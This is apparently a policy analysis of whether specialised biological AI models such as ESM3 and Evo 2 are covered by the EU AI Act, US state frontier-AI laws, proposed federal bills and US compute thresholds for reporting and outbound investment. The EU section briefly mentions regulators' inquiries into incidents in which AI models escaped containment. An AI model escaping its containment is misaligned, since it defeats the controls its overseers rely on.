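| GPT-6.2 Astra | almost certainly | yes | GPAI model, almost certainly presumed to have systemic risk |

The Act covers GPT-6.2 Astra because it writes text and used a great deal of compute. OpenAI must therefore assess the model's biological risks, including those from the GPT-6 family's protein-design ability. ESM3 and Evo 2 were built for biological design, but their developers have no such duty unless one of the arguments below succeeds.

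A biological model made from a chatbot is a different case. If the provider of a GPAI model trains it further on protein data, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so the provider's duties continue. If another company does the further training, that company becomes the provider of a GPAI model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A small company that fine-tunes a large open-weight chatbot for protein work will almost never reach that level.

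### Whether a protein sequence is "language"

Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that the Commission could bring biological models into scope without changing the criterion. Paragraph 17 refers to models that "generate language" and does not specify human language. ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino acids, whose order carries meaning much as word order does. The Commission's examples include the phrase "natural language", but the list is not exhaustive. Hopkins therefore thinks the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, only needs to confirm that biological languages qualify.

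Qureshi and colleagues read the same passage as excluding ESM3. They rely mostly on paragraph 19, where the Commission justifies the language condition by what language lets a model do. A model needs human language to communicate with people, store knowledge in a form they can use and reason in a way they can follow.

The text supports Qureshi and colleagues on this point. In paragraph 19, the Commission contrasts language with every other modality, which makes little sense if "language" includes any sequence a model can process. Hopkins's reading also has no obvious limit. It would seem to include chess games in standard notation, which are ordered strings of symbols with meaning and rules, yet the Commission uses chess models as an example of models without a listed modality.

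The footnote on computer code gives Hopkins some support, because it shows that the Commission did not limit "text" to ordinary prose. But the Commission evidently thought it had to mention code, and it did not mention proteins or DNA.

Hopkins could also cite Ruiz Serra and colleagues, most of whom work for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They sorted 130 biological models by type of input and classed 65% as "language" models, a category that explicitly includes DNA and protein sequences. However, they were classifying engineering methods, and according to a disclaimer in the report, its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

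Some of the arguments made by Qureshi and colleagues are weaker than their conclusion:

- They misplace a bracket when quoting paragraph 17, so that text-to-image and text-to-video appear to be forms of language. In the original they are separate alternatives, which means that language output was never an absolute requirement.
- They write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage, but their own description of the model includes prompts made of keywords about a protein's function. This does not change the result, since the condition concerns output.
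- They reason that if a song generator with narrow language abilities is excluded, a model with no language abilities must be excluded too. But the Commission excludes the song generator for its narrow range of tasks, so that example cannot settle the status of a model with a wider range.

### Whether breadth within biology is enough

Hopkins's other argument relies on paragraph 20 and does not depend on the meaning of "language". Under that paragraph, a model that fails the criterion can still qualify if it has significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Hopkins compares ESM3 with the Commission's account of language models and argues that ESM3 can communicate in protein language, store biological knowledge and reason across sequence, structure and function.

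That comparison relies on a loose sense of "communicate". A list of ESM3's tasks is better evidence. Qureshi and colleagues name five:

- generating new protein sequences
- predicting a protein's structure
- finding a sequence that will fold into a given structure
- annotating a protein's function
- designing a protein through repeated rounds of improvement.

They accept that ESM3 does many kinds of protein work with little retraining, but conclude that the Act does not settle whether generality within one field is enough.

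Several points favour counting ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) requires a model's tasks to be distinct, but not to belong to different fields. Recital 98 bases generality on size and training method and sets no condition on modality. The models the Commission rules out mostly do a single job, whereas ESM3 does several.

Annex XIII gives some further support. Under it, biological sequences can count as evidence that a GPAI model has systemic risk, which implies that at least some GPAI models work with biological sequences. But the legislators may have had only general chatbots in mind, since a chatbot can also take in a DNA sequence.

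Other parts favour exclusion. ESM3's tasks all concern proteins, so they look narrow compared with a chatbot's, which is the comparison the Commission makes in paragraph 19. Qureshi and colleagues add that ESM3 closely matches the excluded models of "physical systems". This argument is less persuasive, because the Commission excludes such a model only if its range of tasks is narrow, and whether ESM3's range is narrow is the point in dispute.

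Hopkins extends the argument to narrower biological models, arguing that scientists can chain them together by using one model's output as another's input. The definition does not support this extension. It requires that the model itself have a wide range of abilities, and also that it can be built into other systems.

Neither side can show that its reading of paragraph 20 is correct, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, the Commission will follow its own guidelines. Hopkins accepts that developers may reasonably conclude from the guidelines that the Act does not cover their biological models. Qureshi and colleagues accept that the Commission could adopt a broader reading of Article 3(63). Their dispute is mostly about the guidelines, and both sides want the Act to cover such models.

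If ESM3 counted as an ordinary GPAI model, its provider would have documentation and copyright duties but no duty to assess biological risks. The provider of an open-weight model such as Evo 2 might have even fewer duties. If its licence met the Commission's conditions for free and open-source release, the provider would mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. GPAI status matters for biosecurity mainly because it allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

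### Proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues discuss four remedies, which the EU could combine.

The Commission could treat ESM3 as a GPAI model under a broad reading of Article 3(63), and then designate it as having systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy because it needs no new law. However, designation would require evidence of high-impact capabilities, and their evidence is weak. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call this a subjective assessment based on the model's documentation, not on measurements. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

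Designation would also come late for the open version, because the usual safeguard is to restrict access and anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it. In May 2026, Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts structures (Biohub, 2026). A decision about ESM3 would not cover these newer models. Hopkins opposes a model-by-model approach for similar reasons, warning that it could treat models unevenly and miss capable ones that nobody refers to the AI Office.

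The Commission could revise the guidelines without involving any other institution. Qureshi and colleagues suggest three versions: dropping the language condition, adding an exception to it, or adding a test for models that do a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. Dropping the condition would leave compute as the only criterion, so a large weather model would meet it and could be excluded only under paragraph 20. A test for breadth within a field would be more precise, but the Commission would have to decide what counts as a separate task.

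All three versions keep the compute threshold, which few biological models reach. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found training-compute figures for 150 models, three-quarters of which used less than 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Changing only the modality criterion would therefore add just a few of the largest models and miss the open version of ESM3, the model that most worries Qureshi and colleagues.

Legislators could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is a GPAI model. This would be the most direct solution, but legislation takes a long time. They would also have to change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which refers only to GPAI models.

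The EU could also regulate biological models through laws other than the AI Act. It could add them to its export control list for goods with both civilian and military uses, or write rules for them into its biotechnology legislation.

Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation together with revised guidelines. Hopkins wants guidance that covers biological models as a class. Hopkins answers the objection that regulation would hold back useful research by saying that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that academic work would keep its exemption. That answer is sound for small academic models, but whether it works for a large, freely released model such as Evo 2 depends on how far the research exemption extends.

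### The position in late 2026

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the criterion for GPAI models in July 2025. The Commission's public list of versions, last updated in the first half of 2026, showed no revision. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and markets change, and has gathered evidence on other ways to assess models. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) published a collection of outside studies on evaluating GPAI models by their generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risks as well as their compute.

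The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024, so even if the Commission decided that ESM3 was a GPAI model, the company would not have to meet the ordinary duties until then.

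In June 2026, the European Commission appointed the members of the scientific panel that can alert it to systemic risks, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions. The panel had also contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which models escaped containment. CBRN risks are among the panel's initial topics, but the Commission's account of the meeting does not mention specialised biological models.

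The Commission is also paying for tests of biological risk. SecureBio and its consortium partners will supply them over three years, including an existing test of virology skills and new tests for threats that current ones miss. The tests are for frontier models and could give the Commission better evidence about what chatbots can do in biology, but they would not settle whether a protein model is a GPAI model.

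### The Joint Research Centre's study

The most detailed official evidence about biological models is the report by Ruiz Serra and colleagues, which the Joint Research Centre announced in *Biological AI models* on 24 August 2026. It covers 480 models, 383 from Epoch AI's database and 97 from reviews of the scientific literature.

Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that the median training compute for biological models was 2.65 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the Commission's threshold for GPAI models. Evo 2 used the most, 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the estimate from its size and training data.

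They also calculated that the compute used for the largest models had grown 9.4-fold a year. They warned that some models could approach or exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a relatively short time, and recommended monitoring. At 9.4-fold a year, the successor to a model with Evo 2's compute would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months. But Epoch AI found that the largest biological training runs were still at about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, which makes such rapid growth doubtful. Even above 10²⁵ FLOP, a biological model would be in the stricter tier only if it was already a GPAI model.

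The report is more useful on a practical problem that new EU definitions would not solve. Ruiz Serra and colleagues conclude that EU laws, including the AI Act, rely on evaluation methods that nobody has yet developed for biological models. Outsiders often cannot examine the models either. For 47% of the models in Epoch AI's database, developers had disclosed nothing about access to parameters or training code.

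Their policy proposals include an independent advisory group on the maturity and biosecurity risks of biological AI, and separate regulatory paths for research tools, medical software and models used as both. They do not propose changing the definition of a GPAI model.

### The proposed Biotech Act

The Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in 2025, and it was still under discussion when Ruiz Serra and colleagues wrote their report. They describe two parts that involve AI or misuse. One would give the European Medicines Agency a larger role in evaluating AI systems used to develop and produce medicines. The other aims to prevent the misuse of "biotechnology products of concern" through screening and the reporting of suspicious transactions.

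Neither part, as they describe it, would require the developer of a protein or DNA model to assess the model's risks before release. The screening rules could still make misuse harder by requiring checks on orders for physical products, whichever model the customer used to design them. Qureshi and colleagues think legislators could use the Biotech Act to require risk assessments for biological AI tools, but note that the initiative is at an early stage.

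## Testing a model against frontier AI laws in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the three now share almost the same definition. A frontier model must be a "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Existing biological models are far below that threshold, and most would probably not count as foundation models either.

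### California's definition

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It is much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

The statute's text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A foundation model is an AI model that meets all of three conditions:

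- "trained on a broad data set"
- "designed for generality of output"
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts.

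California's law does not define "broad", "generality" or "distinctive". Its definition is looser than the EU's in requiring only that a model be adaptable to many tasks, whereas the AI Act requires the model to perform them competently. However, California adds a separate condition about output, which makes its definition stricter in that respect. The law does not list modalities, so nobody needs to decide whether a protein sequence is "language".

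The developer's revenue then determines which duties apply. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the total.

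The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One listed route is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes the same risk from a model below the compute threshold.

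The compute threshold excludes every biological model whose compute is known. Evo 2 used the most of these, and it would still fall below the threshold if its actual compute were ten times the estimate.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the label more important. In its analysis of the final bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reports that, to satisfy opponents, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Without that exclusion, the developer of a smaller biological model would have had to work out whether the model was a foundation model.

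In the law's findings, the legislators acknowledge that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. This passage, too, refers only to foundation models.

### A genome model above the threshold

A DNA model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use twice the compute threshold in California's law, so the law would cover it if it were a foundation model. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP after processing about 33 trillion DNA bases, or nearly four passes through a dataset the size of Evo 2's.

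**Broad data.** The developer could argue that the data is narrow because it is all DNA. But genomes from across the living world are very diverse, and "broad" could refer to the range of subjects as easily as to the range of formats. Genomes might also pass Anderljung and colleagues' suggested test of economic or strategic usefulness, since they are used in medicine, farming and industry.

**Generality of output** is the hardest condition for the model to meet, because the model can produce only DNA sequences and scores for them. On an ordinary reading, the phrase describes a chatbot much better than a model with a four-letter alphabet, although a DNA sequence can encode many different things, from a single protein to a whole genome. The word "designed" also makes the developer's purpose relevant, so a company that advertised its model as a general tool for all of biology would weaken its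 argument for exemption.

The model would probably meet the adaptability condition, because biologists can use DNA models both to predict the effects of mutations and to generate new sequences, and can adapt them further. However, it is unclear whether tasks within one science are "distinctive" enough, and the EU's definition raises the same uncertainty.

Two other parts of the law give some evidence of what the legislators intended. The findings mention advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science as possible benefits of foundation models, which suggests that scientific uses are compatible with the label, although a chatbot that helps scientists could also bring those benefits. Developers must also publish a report listing "the languages supported" and "the modalities of output supported", and the first requirement makes little sense for a genome model.

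Since the model must meet all three conditions, the output condition alone would probably exclude it. A cautious developer might comply anyway, because the case is uncertain.

Even if the model counted as a foundation model, its developer might have few duties. A start-up or research institute with revenue of $500 million or less would have to publish the short report and report incidents, but would not have to assess the model's biological risks. If Google DeepMind built the same model, its parent company's revenue would make DeepMind a large frontier developer with the full set of duties.

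The result is different for a biological model made from a chatbot. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A start-up that fine-tuned a large open-weight chatbot on protein data would itself use only a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so on the most natural reading it would not be a frontier developer, even if the chatbot was a frontier model. If the chatbot's original developer did the same fine-tuning, it might have to publish a new report, because the law covers substantially modified versions of existing frontier models.

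### How one word changed New York's law

New York's first text would have covered the genome model. The RAISE Act, as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) sets it out, applied to any "artificial intelligence model" that met two numerical tests:

- more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute
- a compute cost of more than $100 million, at average US cloud prices.

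That version did not use the term "foundation model". It defined an AI model as an information system, or part of one, that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. It defined AI in terms of predictions, recommendations or decisions. A genome model makes predictions, and neither definition required broad data or general output.

The model would have met the $100 million cost test. Under the European Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's A100 chip, 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 370 million chip-hours. The run would cost more than $100 million at any price above 27 cents per chip-hour, and cloud companies have typically charged well above that for the A100.

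The developer would therefore have had to write a safety and security protocol, describe its tests for critical harm and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included harm from biological weapons. The text exempted accredited universities doing academic research, but not companies or independent research institutes.

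The first text also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. It could therefore have covered a distilled version of the genome model even if training that version took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The amendments were meant to fix this by bringing the Act into line with California's law. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended Act closely tracks California's in many respects.

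The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces "artificial intelligence model" with "foundation model" in its definition of a frontier model and repeats California's three conditions. The new wording probably exempts the genome model, which the first version plainly covered, although the model's compute, cost and capabilities are the same.

Legislators also removed the provision on distillation and the cost test. Removing the cost test would, on its own, have brought in more models. They replaced the $100 million spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, and dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

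The table compares the two versions of the New York law. For companies that develop AI, the results under the amended version also apply in California and Illinois. "Covered" means only that the model is a frontier model. Some duties also depend on the developer's size.

| Model | Over 10²⁶ operations? | New York, first text | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest | no | outside | outside |
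| Evo 2, largest | no | outside | outside |
| Hypothetical genome model | yes | covered | probably outside |
| Weather model | depends on the developer | covered if over both numerical tests | probably outside |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | probably | covered if over both numerical tests | covered if over the threshold |

The main disadvantage of the first text is that it would have required the developer of a very large weather model to have a protocol against critical harm, even if the model had no plausible connection with weapons or crime. Few developers would have faced this problem, because the requirement would have covered only those that had spent more than $100 million on a single training run.

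The amendment has had no practical effect on known biological models. It would affect them if they grew about as large as today's chatbots, or if legislators lowered the threshold but kept the label.

### Illinois and the duty to audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same three conditions for a foundation model, the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same $500 million revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, though large developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks.

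Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks, risk assessments and reports. Because those rules apply to frontier models, the auditor has no duty to examine the same company's specialised protein model if it falls below the threshold.

The three laws treat GPT-6.2 Astra differently from the specialist models it can work with. If Astra exceeds the threshold, OpenAI must apply its safety framework to the model, including to the risk that it gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. OpenAI therefore cannot ignore a risk just because Astra would need a separate protein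 model to complete the work. The protein model's developer has no similar duty to assess how its own model contributes to that risk.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Whether they would apply to a biological model depends on how each bill defines the models it covers.

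The **FRONTIER Act** has the clearest definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any substantial later modification. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

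- A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion.
- A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

A specialist biology company could easily have more than $50 million in revenue, but few could spend $1 billion on AI in three years. The July version would also have let the new regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so the regulator could have narrowed the law but not extended it to smaller models.

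The definition also limited the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could have suspended work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk only if it was a frontier model. Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties in the same areas, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the current proposals would override stronger state laws.

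The discussion draft of the **SAFE AI Act** would go further by requiring models to meet government safety standards and having government evaluators work inside AI companies to test models before use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of the earlier outline, refers to "frontier models" and "frontier artificial intelligence" but gives no compute threshold or other criterion for either term.

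Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. "Most advanced" and "most dangerous" could lead to different definitions. A definition based on training compute or general ability would leave out today's biological models, while one based on dangerous capabilities might include some. This choice would matter more than it does in the state laws, because it would determine whether a developer needed permission to release its model.

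The Great American AI Act, a separate draft from June 2026, uses the same threshold as the states but adds a revenue test for every frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts that test at $50 million. A small institute with less revenue than that would be exempt even if the hypothetical genome model it trained counted as a foundation model.

### China and South Korea

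China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. It classifies risks, including the risk that AI could spread knowledge about biological and other weapons, and sets no compute threshold. It excludes no biological model on the basis of size or type, but it gives developers no precise way to tell which precautions they need.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, identifies "high-impact" AI mainly by its field of use, such as health care or energy. It also imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold the government set at 10²⁶ FLOP, if they meet further conditions on the technology and its effects. These duties apply whether or not the system is a foundation model, and in that respect the Act resembles New York's first text. The hypothetical genome model would meet at least the compute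 condition.

### The case for a general definition

Supporters of the US approach want clear duties for a small number of companies. Franklin said the FRONTIER Act focuses on only a "handful of companies". According to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, a test based on AI spending lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. California's legislators also said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

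Numerical tests serve this aim well. A developer knows its revenue and can estimate training compute in advance from the planned model size and amount of data. Most academic groups and start-ups can therefore see immediately that they are exempt, without paying a lawyer to interpret "generality of output".

The three-part definition of "foundation model" is harder to apply, and California's review process may not improve it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. The required review does not include the definition of "foundation model", even though it meets these criteria least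 well.

### The case against a fixed definition

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) argues that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed it when a US executive order first used it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. The article cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would extend a rule meant for a few exceptional models to many ordinary ones.

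The article also argues that a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. Developers are learning to get the same performance from less training compute. They can also make a small model from a larger one, or use more compute when the model answers questions, which a training threshold does not count. Two models with the same capabilities could therefore face different rules.

These criticisms are persuasive for chatbots, but the projected growth in covered models has little relevance to biological models, whose training runs are much smaller. Raising the threshold to limit how many chatbots are covered would leave biological models even further below it.

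Regular updates could reduce the problem. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. California's legislature would have to act on the department's recommendations. It has already removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust one of the bill's definitions by regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a sensible first step because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason for flexible duties, but they do not help if the definition of a covered model is out of date.

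The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal AI centre define frontier models by their relevant capabilities and update the definition regularly. Such a definition could cover biological models, but only if it dropped the requirement that models be general-purpose. The Center's article describes frontier models as "highly-capable general-purpose models", and under that wording a specialised genome model would remain exempt however capable it became.

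## Checking US federal thresholds, export controls and investment rules

While Congress debates its bills, federal rules on AI models rest mostly on presidential orders and older powers over trade and investment. Two of these rules set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences than for other models. President Donald Trump revoked the first, a reporting duty for developers, in January 2025. The second, which restricts American investment in Chinese companies, is still in force, but in October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed dropping the rule's compute thresholds.

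### The threshold in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government. According to Epoch AI, the reports had to cover the company's development plans, its protection of the model's weights (the trained parameters) and its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous capabilities. The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models required a report. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with:

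- more than 10²⁶ operations, or
- more than 10²³ operations "using primarily biological sequence data".

The order named foundation models, but this interim test referred to "any model". Under that wording, a company only had to know its data and compute to apply the test to a protein model. It did not have to decide whether the model was general enough to be a foundation model, which is the hardest question under the EU and state definitions.

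The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, yet few models exceeded it. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that xTrimo exceeded it by a factor of six and that more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. xTrimo's developers are Chinese, so the US government would have had little power to make them report. The largest version of ESM3, which an American company announced later in 2024, used almost eleven times the threshold amount of training compute, while the two smaller versions fell below it.

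Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the threshold amount of compute, but the Arc Institute released it in February 2025, after the order was revoked. Even if the order had still been in force, it might not have applied, because it placed the duty on companies and the institute is a non-profit. The same doubt would have affected much of the field, because many biological models come from universities.

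The order required developers of models above the threshold to report what tests and precautions they had carried out, but it did not limit the models' training or release. It left the standards for those tests and precautions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, together with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. None of the remaining federal rules requires similar reports from American developers of biological models.

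### What "primarily" leaves out

The lower threshold depended on the share of biological data in training, not the amount. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model from 2022 with 120 billion parameters. Its developers used more than 10²³ operations and included large protein and gene databases in the training data, but most of the data was text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply.

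A larger model shows how much biology could escape in this way. Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula for dense language models, the total is:

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the main public databases hold about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. If the company uses all of them, at an average of 300 amino acids each, they make up 2.1 trillion tokens, or 21% of the data. The compute spent on proteins alone is then:

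6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 19 times the biological threshold and nearly as much as Evo 2's training run. The company still would not have had to report, because 21% is not "primarily" and the total is below 10²⁶. A competitor that trained the same network on only the proteins would have had to report, although it would have used about a fifth of the compute.

Epoch AI thought that such a mixed model might match or exceed smaller models trained only on biology. It offered no test results for this, but OpenAI's protein-design results with GPT-6 have since made it more plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have been reportable under the general threshold. The gap applied to mixed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

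The order also gave no method for measuring the share of biological data. xTrimo's developers trained it on 200 billion amino acids about five times over. If they had also trained it once on 500 billion tokens of text, biological data would have made up 29% of the unique data but 67% of the tokens processed. Whether the model crossed the reporting threshold would have depended on which figure the government used.

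The order also left unclear what counted as sequence data. AlphaFold's developers trained it on three-dimensional structures as well as sequences, and the order did not say how to classify the structures. AlphaFold used too little compute for this to matter in practice.

Even a precise measure would have indicated danger only roughly. Epoch AI found that 97% of entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, came from cellular organisms such as plants, animals and bacteria, and 2% from viruses. The order treated all these entries equally, so the same reporting rule applied to a model of plant proteins as to a model of viral proteins.

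### The surviving threshold

A separate order from August 2023, Executive Order 14105, restricts American investment in sensitive technology in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) put it into effect from 2 January 2025, as part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Trump did not revoke this order, so the Treasury's rule kept a biological threshold after the reporting duty had ended.

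The rule has two levels, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* explains. It prohibits some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others, with no case-by-case review. For AI, the law firm Pillsbury lists these compute thresholds:

| What the Chinese company develops | Training compute | Effect on an American investor |
|---|---|---|
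| AI system trained primarily on biological sequence data | more than 10²⁴ | prohibited |
| Any AI system | more than 10²⁵ | prohibited |
| Any other AI system | more than 10²³ | must notify the Treasury |

The rule can also cover a system because of its intended use, whatever its compute. Robinson Cole, another law firm, notes that the prohibition covers systems for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Investors must notify the Treasury if they invest in a company whose AI system is meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots.

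These tests don't require a model to be general-purpose. They cover a Chinese weather model or video generator trained with more than 10²³ operations, and a robot-control model of any size. The Treasury took its definition of AI from Executive Order 14110, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rules Restricting US Outbound Investment*. That definition still applies, although the order is no longer in effect.

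The investment rule also uses the word "primarily", but there it leaves a smaller gap. Under the reporting order, a mixed model could use up to a thousand times the biological threshold without a report. The investment rule's two prohibition thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, and investors must still notify the Treasury about a model that falls between them. An American investor could therefore fund a Chinese company that built the mixed model described above, with its 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but would have to notify the Treasury. The investor could not fund a company that trained only the protein part.

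ESM3 and Evo 2 are American, so the rule doesn't cover investments in their developers. For xTrimo, the two estimates of its compute fall on either side of 10²⁴. Investing in its developer would require notification under the better-supported estimate, which is based on its token count, but would be prohibited under the estimate based on its chips. There is no case-by-case review, so the investor has to choose an estimate and bear the risk of being wrong.

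According to the National Law Review, the rule exempts a company that customises someone else's AI model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. A Chinese laboratory could therefore fine-tune a chatbot on protein work for its own research without becoming a restricted investment. A start-up that sold the adapted model would not be exempt.

### From the current rule to a flat ban

Congress gave the investment programme a basis in statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, enacted on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes the purpose as ensuring that the programme no longer depends entirely on an executive order. The Act gives the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then.

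Congress codified the two levels of restriction but evidently not the compute figures, because the Treasury now proposes to abandon them. Its draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), appeared on 22 October 2026 and is open for comment until 7 December. The main change for AI, summarised in WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments in China* (2026), is a proposed ban on investment in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system".

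The label "super intelligence" is much broader than it sounds, and includes systems that are not superhuman or even very capable. Stan (2026) explains in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in federal usage, and the draft follows that usage. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the term covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

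Rhodium Group says the thresholds were dropped because AI is progressing so fast that it is hard for any single benchmark to identify advanced models. This is a good reason for chatbots but a weaker one for biological models, because their largest training runs have stayed at about 10²⁴ operations and the current threshold still identifies them.

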